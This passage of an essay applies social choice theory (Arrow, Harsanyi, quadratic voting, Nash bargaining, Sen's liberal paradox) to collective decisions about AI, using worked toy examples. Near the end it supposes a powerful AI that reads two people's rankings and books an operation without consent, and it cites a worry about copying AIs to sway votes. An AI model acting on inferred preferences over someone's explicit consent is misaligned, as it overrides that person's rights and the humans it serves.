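But opinions don't have to fit a line perfectly. If only 18 of the 32 augmentation seekers moved L above N, L would beat N by 51 to 49 and still beat F. Discussion might produce a change that large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which researchers recorded people's rankings before and after group deliberation. The results were consistent with discussion moving preferences towards a single line, although the evidence is still limited. Discussion might sway augmentation seekers who had never considered how an opt-in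 system could limit inequality, but it would probably have less effect on those who had considered it and still thought the result unfair.

### Strength of feeling, and rights

Suppose the discussion succeeds completely and L beats N by 65 to 35. Like most of the polls, the ballots wouldn't show how much the 35 opponents cared. Majority rule produces the most total utility if everyone has the same amount at stake. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that when stakes differ, weighting each person's vote by her stake maximizes the total. If the opponents had twice as much at stake as everyone else, N would beat L by 70 to 65. But that calculation requires a common scale for different people's stakes, which Arrow thought impossible.

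A Borda count gives an option more points for being several places ahead, but this doesn't measure strength of feeling, because L2 put an extra place between options without making anyone feel more strongly about them. Voters could instead grade each option, from "excellent" to "terrible", and the group could rank the options by their median grades. With an odd number of voters, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions when they are adapted to allow for grades, and Arrow acknowledged in 2012 that grading "changes the nature of voting". It works only if people mean much the same thing by each grade. If one person's "terrible" is another's "poor", the grades may provide no more information than rankings do, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's then applies.

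A majority may also have no right to decide some matters, however strongly its members feel. Suppose F included a brain implant for every citizen and won 99 to 1. Most people would say the 99 still had no right to operate on the one who refused. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argued that each person should have the final say over some private matters, but he also proved that even a minimal version of this principle can conflict with the Pareto principle.

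A right to refuse an implant protects the person who refuses and leaves the other 99 free to have one. An opponent who claimed a similar right over whether advanced AI should exist would be asking for much more, because honouring her claim would stop everyone else from having it.

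## How should a few strong wishes count against many weak ones?

The 70 residents of an apartment block are deciding whether to install an AI service in their shared lounge. It would answer questions, book repairs and talk to anyone who walked in. For 60 residents it would be a small convenience, worth 1 unit of utility each. The other 10 are abstainers who would stop using the lounge, and each would lose 10 units. In a majority vote, the residents would approve the service by 60 to 10. If they decided by total utility, they would reject it, because the net effect is 60 − 100 = −40.

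The total is a good guide only if adding is the right way to combine people's utilities and one resident's unit of utility is the same size as another's.

### Why add?

Jeremy Bentham and later utilitarians told people to maximise the sum of well-being, but gave little reason for summing it. The economist John Harsanyi gave one in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He assumed that each person's preferences and the group's preferences obey expected utility theory, in which the value of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. He also assumed a version of the Pareto principle, that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. He concluded from these assumptions that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

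*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a version of the argument that needs almost no mathematics. It uses a slightly stronger Pareto principle, under which the group also prefers a gamble that is better for someone and worse for nobody. Ruth and Omar, the flatmates who disagreed about a voice assistant, can illustrate the argument. On a scale from 0 to 1, an assistant in Omar's room scored 0.9 for Ruth and 0.4 for him. The group's score is 0 when both get their worst result and 1 when both get their best. What should the group's score be for an assistant in Omar's room?

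Suppose the flatmates could face either of two coin tosses. In toss A, heads gives Ruth her 0.9 result and Omar his 0.4 result, while tails gives both their worst. In toss B, heads gives Ruth her 0.9 result and Omar his worst, while tails gives Ruth her worst and Omar his 0.4 result. In both tosses, each flatmate has a 50% chance of the better result and a 50% chance of the worst. Both are therefore indifferent between the tosses, and so is the group.

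If toss B lands heads, Ruth's score is 0.9, which means her result is exactly as good for her as a 90% chance of her best and a 10% chance of her worst. Omar gets his worst either way, so the group is also indifferent between Ruth's result and that gamble. If the group's score is *w* when Ruth gets her best and Omar his worst, its score for heads is 0.9*w*. By the same reasoning, its score for tails is 0.4*v*, where *v* is the group's score when Omar gets his best and Ruth her worst.

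Toss B is therefore worth half of 0.9*w* plus half of 0.4*v*. Toss A is worth half of the unknown score, since tails adds nothing. The tosses are equally good, so the unknown score is 0.9*w* + 0.4*v*, the sum of Ruth's and Omar's utilities, each multiplied by its own weight.

Harsanyi's premises don't determine the weights, so the flatmates still can't work out what to do. Having no assistant scores 1 for Ruth and 0 for Omar, so the group's score for it is *w*. An assistant in Omar's room scores higher only if Ruth's weight is less than four times Omar's.

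The premises can also be disputed. An egalitarian could prefer toss A, because toss B always leaves one flatmate with the worst result while the other does better. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that the argument also fails when people assign different probabilities to the same events. People disagree widely about what advanced AI will do, so whoever adds up their utilities must first choose one set of probabilities for everyone, which overrules somebody's beliefs.

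The technical problems look smaller. Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later economists proved the result in other ways. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if a group violates the Pareto principle only slightly, its utility is still close to a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

### Do the numbers measure well-being?

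Ruth's score of 0.9 came from comparing a sure thing with a lottery, so it could mean either that she hardly minds the assistant or that she minds it a good deal but is too cautious to risk getting her worst option.

Amartya Sen made this kind of objection to Harsanyi in the 1970s, and the economist John Weymark developed it. They accepted that Harsanyi might have shown that a group should maximise a sum of utilities. But they argued that those utilities describe choices under risk, and that he had not shown that they measure how well people's lives go.

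Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the gap with a person whose utility is the square root of her well-being, which makes her cautious about gambling with it. If two such people have 5 units of well-being each, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other has none, the sum is about 3.2. Total well-being is the same in both cases, so a utilitarian would be indifferent, but Harsanyi's sum is higher for the equal split. When people are cautious about risk, adding up their utilities therefore gives extra weight to those who are worse off.

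Harsanyi replied impatiently that if a sum of utilities is going to decide policy anyway, refusing to call them welfare is a "cumbersome camouflage operation". The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks he missed Sen's point but had a good excuse. She argues that before decision theory, nobody had settled what it meant for one gain in well-being to be twice as large as another, just as calling one box "twice the size" of another is unclear until we know whether size means height or volume. If so, Harsanyi was free to define the comparison by people's preferences between gambles. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) answered Sen differently, by strengthening the theorem's assumptions so that its conclusion would be utilitarian. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, conceded that he and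 Sen had overlooked a feature of expected utility theory, but he did not accept other philosophers' defence of Harsanyi based on it.

Greaves has a good answer to the charge that Harsanyi confused two quantities, but it is less useful to the residents, because if the meaning of "twice as large" is open, choosing a different meaning could reverse their decision. One alternative is to ask how long a person would put up with one situation in exchange for a year in a better one. If that method put each abstainer's loss at 5 units instead of 10, the total would be +10 and the service would go ahead.

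### Is one person's unit the same as another's?

Even if an AI could perfectly measure the strength of each resident's wishes, it would still need a way to compare them between residents. The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) argued that science can't make such comparisons. Observers can find out whether someone prefers bread to cake by asking her or watching what she buys, but no test will settle whether she gets more satisfaction from her income than her neighbour gets from his. Asking them both doesn't help, because each may claim to feel more. Testing their blood, Robbins wrote, "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". The same objection would apply to an AI that inferred people's feelings from their pulse or tone of voice.

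Robbins imagined a visitor who insisted that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. Robbins thought we might find the claim hateful but couldn't refute it. He was willing to assume that people in similar circumstances have equal capacities for satisfaction, but he regarded this as a convenient convention, not a scientific finding.

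Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replied that people compare each other's satisfaction all the time. For example, someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert will consider which friend would enjoy it most. He thought a person's satisfaction depends on her situation and her psychological characteristics, which result from her genes, education and experience, and that the laws governing this relationship are the same for everyone. Because we know those laws poorly, we will often misjudge people, especially those from other backgrounds, but he argued that such mistakes don't make the comparisons meaningless.

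Harsanyi admitted that some comparisons might be impossible. If a group of people claims to get intense pleasure from an obscure kind of abstract art, an outsider may be unable to tell whether they are deceiving themselves. He thought few public decisions depended on comparisons like that. Decisions about AI may be an exception. What a resident gains when a repair gets booked sooner is fairly easy to estimate, but what an abstainer loses when a machine is listening in a room she loved is much harder.

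### Putting everyone on the same scale

A decider who can't compare people's feelings could adopt a convention like Robbins's and give everyone's preferences the same size. The simplest way is *range normalisation*, which subtracts each person's lowest score from all her scores, then divides the results by the gap between her highest and lowest scores, so that everyone's scores run from 0 to 1.

In the lounge, each user's gain is still 1, but each abstainer's loss shrinks from 10 to 1. The total changes from −40 to 60 − 10 = +50, and the service goes ahead. With only two options, this amounts to a majority vote.

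*Variance normalisation* uses all of a person's scores instead of just the highest and lowest. It divides each score by her standard deviation, a measure of how spread out her scores are, so that everyone's scores have the same spread. The standard deviation is calculated by squaring each score's distance from her average score, averaging the squares and taking the square root.

With two options, variance normalisation also amounts to a majority vote. To see how it differs with three, suppose the block has 32 abstainers and 60 users, and the residents can also choose an AI service that records conversations. Abstainers find both services equally bad. Users like the ordinary service best and the recording service least, and they rate having no service halfway between the two.

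| | No service | AI service | AI service that records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each abstainer, by range | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each user, by range | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total by range** | 62 | 60 | 0 |
| Each abstainer, by variance | 2.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Each user, by variance | 1.22 | 2.45 | 0 |
| **Total by variance** | 141 | 147 | 0 |

Range normalisation leads to refusing the service, while variance normalisation leads to approving it. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends the variance method as a way of giving everyone "equal say". The paper is mainly about weighing moral theories against each other, but it applies the same mathematics to people. It objects to range normalisation mainly because that method gives too much influence to anyone who sorts nearly everything into two groups, acceptable and unacceptable. Many opponents of AI probably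 think that way, so the choice of method affects how much their wishes count against those of people with more graded views.

But variance normalisation, like the Borda count, can produce a different winner when a similar option is added. Suppose someone adds a second recording service from another supplier, and everyone dislikes it as much as the first. Under range normalisation, the ordinary service still loses by 62 to 60. Under variance normalisation, having no service now wins by about 146 to 145.

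The paper recommends normalising across all the decisions a person might face, rather than within each one. The abstainers could then have more at stake in the lounge than their neighbours, provided they had less at stake elsewhere. But a decider would need to know how every resident felt about a vast number of other choices.

Both methods give each person's preferences the same total weight, however intense they are. That stops someone with extreme feelings, whom philosophers call a *utility monster*, from dictating every decision, but it also ignores real differences. If the ten abstainers in the first example really would lose ten times as much as each user gained, stretching the scales discards the most important fact about the case. The methods also give a wish to spite the neighbours as much weight as a wish for quiet.

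### Making strength costly to claim

Normalising at least limits what people can gain by exaggerating. If the residents simply added up the reported numbers, each user could claim to gain 2 units instead of 1, and the service would win by 120 to 100. The abstainers could respond by claiming to lose 20 each, and soon the numbers would no longer show how strongly people felt.

But some exaggeration still works after normalising. In the three-option example, a user can lower her score for having no service from 0.5 to 0 by pretending she finds it as bad as being recorded. If 5 of the 60 users do this, the range total for having no service falls to 59.5, and the AI service wins with 60.

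Constitutions often protect minorities with supermajority rules, which don't require anyone to report how strongly they feel. *Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) calls this protection crude. Under a two-thirds rule, a minority of 32% can't stop a proposal that would ruin it, even though a minority of 34% could stop one that barely affected it. The ten abstainers are only 14% of the block, so they couldn't stop a proposal on their own. Supermajority rules can also hurt minorities who need the law to change. Southern senators used the filibuster to hold up civil rights legislation that most Americans supported.

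Posner and Weyl propose *quadratic voting*, in which people buy votes at a total cost equal to the square of the number they buy. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. Each extra vote costs more than the last, so a voter stops buying when the next one isn't worth the price. If people can buy fractions of a vote, and they all think an extra vote has the same small chance of changing the result, someone with ten times as much at stake buys ten times as many votes.

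Suppose each user in the lounge example buys one vote for 1 credit. Each abstainer then buys ten votes for 100 credits, and the service loses by 100 votes to 60. The 40-vote margin matches the original total of −40. A user could still pretend to care as much as an abstainer, but she would have to spend 100 credits instead of 1.

Lalley and Weyl (2018) show that, under these assumptions about voters, charging the square of the number of votes is the only pricing rule that gives the best result. If every vote cost the same, a person who thought one vote worth buying would have reason to keep buying, and whoever cared most or had the most money would decide the outcome. If the cost were the cube of the number of votes, each abstainer would buy only about 3.2 votes for every one a user bought, and the service would win by 60 votes to 32.

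Groups can cheat, however, because one person needs 100 credits to buy ten votes, while ten people who buy one vote each need only 10 credits in total. If the users all agreed to buy two votes each, for 4 credits apiece, they would beat the abstainers by 120 to 100.

Inequality is a bigger problem when the credits are real money. Suppose ten rich residents would gain 4 units each from the service, while 60 poorer residents would lose 1 unit each. The service would cause a net loss of 20 units, and a majority would correctly vote against it. But if a dollar matters half as much to the rich, they will pay twice as much per unit of utility. Each rich resident then buys 8 votes for every one a poorer neighbour buys, and the service wins by 80 to 60.

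Rich residents would have no advantage if everyone got the same number of credits, which they couldn't buy or sell and could spread over many decisions. *Impartiality and democracy* describes a broader shift among theorists from trading votes for money to using credits of this kind. However, the credits no longer show who cares more overall, only which of the decisions on offer each person cares about most, much as normalising across many decisions would.

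Credits therefore suit an apartment block whose residents vote regularly. Residents who use AI can save their credits for votes on the laundry room or the garden, while those who avoid it spend heavily on keeping it out of the lounge. In a single referendum on whether advanced AI should exist, people would have no other votes to save for, so everyone with a view would spend all their credits and the larger side would win, as in an ordinary vote.

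## What would be fair between groups?

Adding up everyone's utilities can produce the largest total and still leave some people with nothing. Suppose that someone has solved the problem of comparing people's feelings, and that everyone's utility lies on one scale from 0 to 10. A population of 10 opponents, 50 users and 40 augmentation seekers must choose between no AI, limited AI and full involvement. (These augmentation seekers prefer limited AI to none, unlike the ones in the voting example.)

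| | No AI | Limited AI | Full involvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each of 10 opponents | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Each of 50 users | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Each of 40 augmentation seekers | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| **Sum for all 100 people** | 250 | 590 | 750 |
| **Lowest score** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Product of the three groups' scores** | 0 | 96 | 0 |

Full involvement has the highest total score, although the opponents get 0. *Maximin* means choosing the option that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. Here that option is limited AI, because no group scores below 3.

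Multiplying the groups' scores also favours limited AI, since a score near zero for any group pulls the product down however well the others do. But this gives 10 opponents as much influence as 50 users. Multiplying all 100 individual scores would correct that, but the opponents' zeros would still rule out full involvement. If each opponent scored 0.2 instead of 0, full involvement would win. The result therefore depends heavily on where the scale starts, and nothing so far has fixed that.

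### When one person is worst off

Maximin ignores how many people are worst off and how much everyone else gives up to help them. Suppose the augmentation seekers scored 1 without AI instead of 0, and one of the ten opponents found even limited AI nearly unbearable and scored it 0.9. The lowest score would be 1 without AI and 0.9 with limited AI, so maximin would now favour having no AI. That choice would raise the lowest score by 0.1 but lower the total by about 298. One person would have a veto, and others could get one by claiming to suffer even more.

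The philosopher John Rawls's *difference principle* is narrower than maximin, with which he is often associated. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* states it, the principle requires inequalities of income, wealth, powers and prerogatives to benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Basic liberties and fair opportunities take priority over this principle. An opponent of AI with a high salary and a seat in parliament is not among the least advantaged, however much she hates AI, while a keen user who loses his job to it might be.

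Maximin also ignores improvements that don't reach the worst off. If a better version of full involvement raised every user from 7 to 9 and changed nothing else, its lowest score would still be 0, so the two versions would rank equally under maximin. Sen made this objection to the difference principle in 1970, according to *Original position arguments*. Some philosophers prefer a form of maximin that compares the worst off first and, if they are tied, the next worst off. This would count the improvement for users, but it wouldn't remove the single opponent's veto, because 1 and 0.9 are not tied.

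### Shares in proportion

A middle course is to give each group influence in proportion to its size. If the 100 people had $100 million of public research money, the opponents could direct $10 million, perhaps to medicine that doesn't need advanced AI. The users would direct $50 million and the augmentation seekers $40 million. The opponents couldn't block the others' projects, but they could still fund some of their own.

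Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, study the same idea for one person who is torn between moral theories. In their example, Jane is giving away her fortune. One moral theory implies that she should fund deworming pills for distant children, and another implies that she should support local soup kitchens. They think she should split the money according to how confident she is in each theory. They also describe several cases in which splitting fails, and groups would have the same problems.

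Some choices can't be split. If one moral theory requires pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers and another forbids it, you can't partly follow both. The choice of whether advanced AI should exist is similar. If a tenth of the population wants a world without it, they can't have a tenth of that world, though a lottery could give them a one-in-ten chance of getting it.

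Splitting can also be the worst option for everyone. In another case, 10 giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Two theories disagree about which shaft to block with bricks, but dividing the bricks between the shafts kills all the animals. The augmentation seekers in the voting example, who thought a half-augmented society was the worst outcome, would object to proportional shares for the same reason.

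Finally, the shares can cancel out. If Jane gives half her money to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, the world's population does not change. Malaria nets would have been a better use of the money according to both of the theories she is torn between. Opponents and augmentation seekers could waste their shares in a similar way, on rival advertising campaigns about AI, when both groups would have preferred a new hospital. Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that Jane should choose what two sensible people, each holding one of the theories, would agree to by bargaining.

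### The Nash bargaining solution

The standard account of what such people would agree on comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who could both gain by cooperating, but in more than one way. He measured each person's gain from the *baseline*, which is what happens if they reach no agreement, and he set three conditions for the bargain:

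- No other bargain is better for both people.
- If the two people's positions are mirror images, they gain equally.
- If some bargains they didn't choose become unavailable, their choice stays the same.

Multiplying all of one person's utility numbers by the same positive amount must not change the bargain either. Nash proved that only the bargain with the largest product of the two people's gains meets all the conditions.

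To see why, we can rescale the two people's numbers so that this bargain gives each of them a gain of 1. No available bargain can then have gains totaling more than 2. If one did, they could agree to a lottery with a small chance of that bargain and a large chance of the original one, and the product of their expected gains would be higher than the original bargain's product of 1. Next, we can add imaginary bargains to make the set symmetric between the two people, while still allowing no gains that total more than 2. In this larger set they should gain equally and waste nothing, which means a gain of 1 each. Removing the imaginary bargains doesn't change their choice.

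In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his. Nash's method chooses this swap because the product of their gains is 60, and no other swap gives a larger product. Bill's units needn't be the same size as Jack's, so the method avoids the comparisons between people that Robbins thought science could not make.

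But Nash was working out what two equally skilled bargainers should expect to get, which may differ from what they deserve. He also allowed lotteries, though few people would want to decide the existence question by chance. In the 100-person example, if zero on everyone's scale is the baseline, a one-in-three chance of no AI and a two-in-three chance of full involvement beats limited AI, with a product of about 126 compared with 96.

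The solution is simpler when people can pay each other. They choose the option that creates the most total value, then use payments to give everyone the same profit.

### Who should pay whom?

Suppose the opponents and the augmentation seekers negotiate as two parties and measure their utility in money. Without AI, the opponents have 1 unit and the augmentation seekers have 0, while with AI, the opponents have 0 and the augmentation seekers have 3. AI raises the total from 1 to 3, and the parties can divide those 3 units however they like.

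| Baseline | Opponents start with | Seekers start with | Gain to share | Opponents end with | Seekers end with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| AI exists | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

If the baseline is no AI, the augmentation seekers need the opponents' agreement to build it. The seekers gain 3 units from the AI and the opponents lose 1, so after the seekers pay the opponents 2, each side is 1 unit better off. If the baseline is that AI exists, the two sides have nothing left to gain from a deal, and the opponents get nothing. The AI exists in both cases and nobody's preferences have changed, but the augmentation seekers are 2 units better off in the second.

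A different formula wouldn't help. The philosopher David Gauthier proposed dividing each party's gain by the most it could have gained, then choosing the outcome that makes the smallest of these fractions as large as possible. In this example, his formula gives the same results as Nash's. The two can disagree in other cases, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), none of the main formulas is clearly best. Nash's, for instance, can leave someone worse off after new options are added, even if all of them are more favourable to her.

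Nash could take the baseline for granted because he assumed that neither person could affect the other without consent. If Bill and Jack don't agree on a swap, they both go home with what they brought. Opponents and augmentation seekers have no such baseline, because if their talks fail, either somebody builds the AI or nobody does, and both groups have to live with the result.

One approach is to predict what would happen if the parties fought. Suppose the augmentation seekers would build the AI anyway, but lawsuits and sabotage would cut their benefit from 3 units to 1. Peace would then save 2 units, and splitting those equally would give the opponents 1 and leave the augmentation seekers with 2. The opponents would do better than if AI existed and they didn't fight it, but only because they could cause trouble. *A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem* (Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator,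 1977) treats the status quo and the parties' threats as separate influences on the final bargain. That may describe negotiations more accurately, but it doesn't make the threats fair.

Rawls dismissed agreements of this kind as giving "to each according to his threat advantage". He argued that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that people accumulate over time (quoted in Otsuka, 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*). A company that has already built the data centres and trained the model has such an advantage.

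Gauthier (1986) also rejected threats as a baseline in *Morals by agreement*. He added a condition, the *proviso*, that nobody may better themselves by worsening someone else's situation. Lehning (1990) explains in *Right Constraints?* that worsening is judged against how the other person would have fared if you had been absent. Failing to help people doesn't count as worsening their situation.

Both groups can appeal to the proviso. Without the augmentation seekers, nobody in the example would build the AI and the opponents would have 1. By building it without the opponents' agreement, the augmentation seekers gain 3 and reduce the opponents to 0. But without the opponents, the augmentation seekers would have 3, and a ban reduces them to 0. The two claims add up to 4 units, and only 3 exist. Gauthier allowed people to worsen others' situations when necessary to avoid worsening their own.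 That exception helps the opponents before anyone builds the AI, since they are defending what they have. Afterwards it helps people who have come to depend on the AI, such as a patient who speaks through an implant.

So the timing of the bargaining matters, which is a good reason not to use whatever exists at the time as the baseline. A developer who expected to negotiate from that baseline could save 2 units by building first and asking later. But a baseline fixed permanently in the past would let anyone who disliked an invention, even a vaccine, charge everyone else for using it.

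It seems fairest to treat AI systems that already exist differently from those that don't. For a much more powerful AI that nobody has built, the baseline should be a world without it, and its supporters should expect to compensate people whose lives it would make worse. But banning today's chatbots would take something away from the people who use them. Opponents can still ask for compensation for any harm the chatbots cause them, but they have a weaker claim to be paid just for allowing chatbots to exist.

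If one country refuses to build the more powerful AI, another may build it anyway, and a government would be foolish to ignore that when choosing a policy. But this is a forecast about power, like the prediction about lawsuits and sabotage. Even if that forecast is correct and a world without the AI was never available, whoever builds it may still owe something to the people it harms.

### What payment can't settle

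Compensation could settle much of the dispute among the original 100 people. In a move from limited AI to full involvement, each opponent loses 3 units, each user loses 1, and each augmentation seeker gains 6. If each augmentation seeker gave up 2 of those 6 units, the total of 80 would exactly cover everyone else's losses. Each opponent would then have 3 units, and each user and augmentation seeker would have 8. Nobody would be worse off than with limited AI, and the total would still be 750.

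This requires somebody to make the payments. Economists sometimes count a change as an improvement if the winners *could* compensate the losers, whether or not they do. By that test, full involvement is an improvement on limited AI even if the opponents receive nothing.

Payment also has to replace what people lose. A translator who opposes AI because it will take her work might accept a pension. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone can't be compensated afterwards, but she might accept a smaller risk and a payment in advance.

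Others object on principle. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* examined attitudes to four uses of AI. Most opponents of three of these uses (AI-generated art, AI companionship and legal AI) disregarded the potential risks and benefits. The researchers also invited earlier participants back, some 573 days later, for a task in which they could use AI. People whose moral objections had been one standard deviation stronger used AI 42% less, even when it would have helped them.

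The same research found that most participants did not oppose using AI, so such objectors are probably a minority. People who aren't swayed by AI's benefits might also still accept some payment. But some opponents might well regard an offer as a bribe, and neither baseline works well for them. If the baseline is a world without AI, no payment will persuade them to accept it, and the augmentation seekers stay at 0. If the baseline is a world with AI, the opponents get nothing they value.

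Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, grants that a non-negotiable objection to AI could be reasonable, then asks whether it is. Even if the objection is unreasonable, someone has to decide how to treat the people who hold it. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that two people can hold opposite principles and refuse to trade them against anything. One person might believe that nobody may pollute heavily, and the other that nobody may restrict how people drive. An AI that tried to measure the strength of their views could find them infinitely strong in opposite directions. It could cap the strength it assigns to anyone's views, but that would misrepresent what these people believe.

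A negotiator might still get the groups to sign an agreement. In *Bargaining and Compromise*, Luban (1985) considered how to judge agreements that end a conflict by compromising the parties' moral principles, and admitted that he had no solution.

### Who gets a place at the table?

Every calculation so far has assumed that the right 100 people were taking part. Baum argues that anyone who designs an AI to follow society's views must first decide whose views count (*standing*), how to *measure* those views, and how to *aggregate* them. The designer can't leave these decisions to the AI, because the AI would need an initial list of people to consult about who else belongs on it. Similarly, women in the United States first gained the vote because men, who already had it, voted to give it to them.

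Bargaining is an especially bad way to decide who has standing, because people need something to offer or the power to disrupt the negotiation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* notes that this threatens to exclude severely disabled people and the global poor. A country without an AI industry is in a similar position, since it has no models to withhold and little power to stop others from building them.

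Suppose the 100 people in the table live in a country with an AI industry, and another 200 live in a country without one. Many of the 200 have never heard of advanced AI, so someone has to estimate how it would affect them. If they would lose their export work to AI and the profits would go abroad, they might score 4 with no AI, 2 with limited AI and 1 with full involvement. Including them changes the totals to 1,050, 990 and 950, so the no-AI option wins. If AI would instead give them cheap medical advice, and their scores were 4, 5 and 6, full involvement would win with 1,950. The result can therefore depend both on whether the 200 are counted and on how their scores are estimated.

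Children raise a milder version of the problem. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and elections exclude them. Baum thinks this may not matter much if their parents have standing, because parents care about their children's future. Parents can still misjudge what their children want, particularly when the children will live with AI for much longer.

Future people can't answer a survey, so someone alive now has to speak for them. They could vastly outnumber everyone alive today, so if a decider added up everyone's utilities, a small error in guessing what future people wanted could outweigh everything the present population wanted. Some future people might also exist only because of the decision. Baum gives the example of "posthumans", people whom technology has changed so much that they are no longer ordinary humans. If most people today would rather stay as they are, whether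 posthumans ever exist could depend on whether the AI's designer counts the wishes of posthumans who don't exist yet.

People's wishes are difficult to measure, even when those people are living adults who know about the issue. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her behaviour would speed, while one that learned from her answers to a questionnaire would save energy. A designer would face the same choice with people who oppose AI but use it at work.

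Microsoft's chatbot Tay shows what can happen when nobody plans how an AI should combine input from different people. Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and a few persistent ones taught it to be obscene. Learning this way would also leave out people who choose not to use the AI, much as collecting ratings from crowdworkers does.

Baum concludes that consulting society gives designers weak support and limited guidance, because they must make so many ethical choices before they begin. That seems too pessimistic, at least about the support. Baum accepts that consultation can lead designers to impose their own views less, and people who would otherwise have no say have good reason to want that.

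A more serious worry is that people could abuse the choice of who counts. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum warns that someone who wanted a particular result could try to change the makeup of society through fertility policy or even genocide. This could be much easier if AIs had standing, because a developer who was losing a vote could make a million copies of an AI that shared its view.

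## Should wishes about other people's lives count?

After settling whose wishes to weigh, an AI still has to choose which of those wishes to include. Many are external preferences, meaning preferences about how other people live. For example, someone who opposes AI may want nobody else to use it, and someone who wants to be augmented may want his reluctant friends to join him. Ignoring such wishes seems undemocratic, but counting them can take away people's control over their own lives.

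### One place and two people

A clinic has one place left on a programme that links a patient's memory to an AI. Ann finds such links degrading and would like the place to stay empty, but if somebody has to take it, she would rather take it herself than think of Ben enjoying it. Ben wants the link, but he would be even happier if Ann had to take it, because she has lectured him on the subject for years.

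| | Ann | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First choice | Nobody has the link | Ann has it |
| Second choice | Ann has it | Ben has it |
| Third choice | Ben has it | Nobody has it |

Suppose Ann and Ben each have the final say over their own brain. Choosing between "Ann" and "nobody" affects only Ann's brain, so her preference settles it, and "nobody" ranks above "Ann". Choosing between "Ben" and "nobody" affects only Ben's, so "Ben" ranks above "nobody". But Ann and Ben both prefer "Ann" to "Ben", so by the Pareto principle "Ann" ranks above "Ben", which makes the ranking a cycle.

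Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that the problem is general. If a method accepts every possible set of rankings, respects unanimous preferences, and gives just two people the final say over one private matter each, it will sometimes produce a cycle. Sen never assumed independence, so giving it up, as many critics of Arrow's theorem recommend, doesn't help. In his example, a prude wants nobody to read a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, while a less prudish man would most like the prude to read it.

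The cycle arises because Ann and Ben each have wishes about the other's brain. If they cared only about their own, Ben would take the place and neither would mind.

### Trading rights away

Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people should be able to waive their rights. Ann could agree to take the place if Ben gave up his claim to it. They would both prefer this to Ben having the link, so the outcome would satisfy the Pareto principle without anyone overruling either of them. The law professor Howard Chang defends this solution in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000). He argues that if liberals want people to run their own lives, they should let people make bargains, even for motives that others find odd.

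Sen objected that whenever rights and unanimity conflict, Gibbard's scheme overrides the rights, even though the unanimity comes from people meddling in each other's affairs. He also pointed out that the bargain would be hard to enforce. Ben can't make Ann use the link once she has it, just as nobody could make the prude read the book at home. And people who believe in minding their own business might not want such a bargain.

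Chang answers that enforcement is a practical problem and doesn't show that the trade would be bad if it could happen. If Ann or Ben refuses the trade on principle, they don't both prefer "Ann", so there is no conflict to resolve. Sen resisted this by distinguishing what people choose from what would make them happy. Both might be happier with a deal that one of them turns down, but Chang says people are entitled to turn down happiness.

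Chang seems to have the stronger argument as long as Ann and Ben bargain for themselves. But a powerful AI that could read both rankings might skip the bargaining, work out that they both prefer "Ann" to "Ben", and book her operation. That would violate her right, because her preference alone doesn't waive it. Ann has to agree, and a patient can normally change her mind right up to the surgery.

### Rights before rankings

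The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that rights remove some options and society can then rank whatever is left. He thought it was a mistake to treat rights as part of the ranking, and wrote in a passage Mezzetti quotes that they "do not determine a social ordering". Ann uses her right to refuse the link, which rules out "Ann". Ben uses his right to accept it, which rules out "nobody". Only "Ben" remains, so there is nothing to rank and no cycle.

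Suzumura traces to this remark a family of later theories that treat rights as moves in a game. Ann has a right over her brain if she is free to accept or refuse the link, whatever outcome her move and Ben's produce together. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura argued in *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992) that Sen's formulation often clashes with the ordinary idea of a right, and proposed one of these theories instead.

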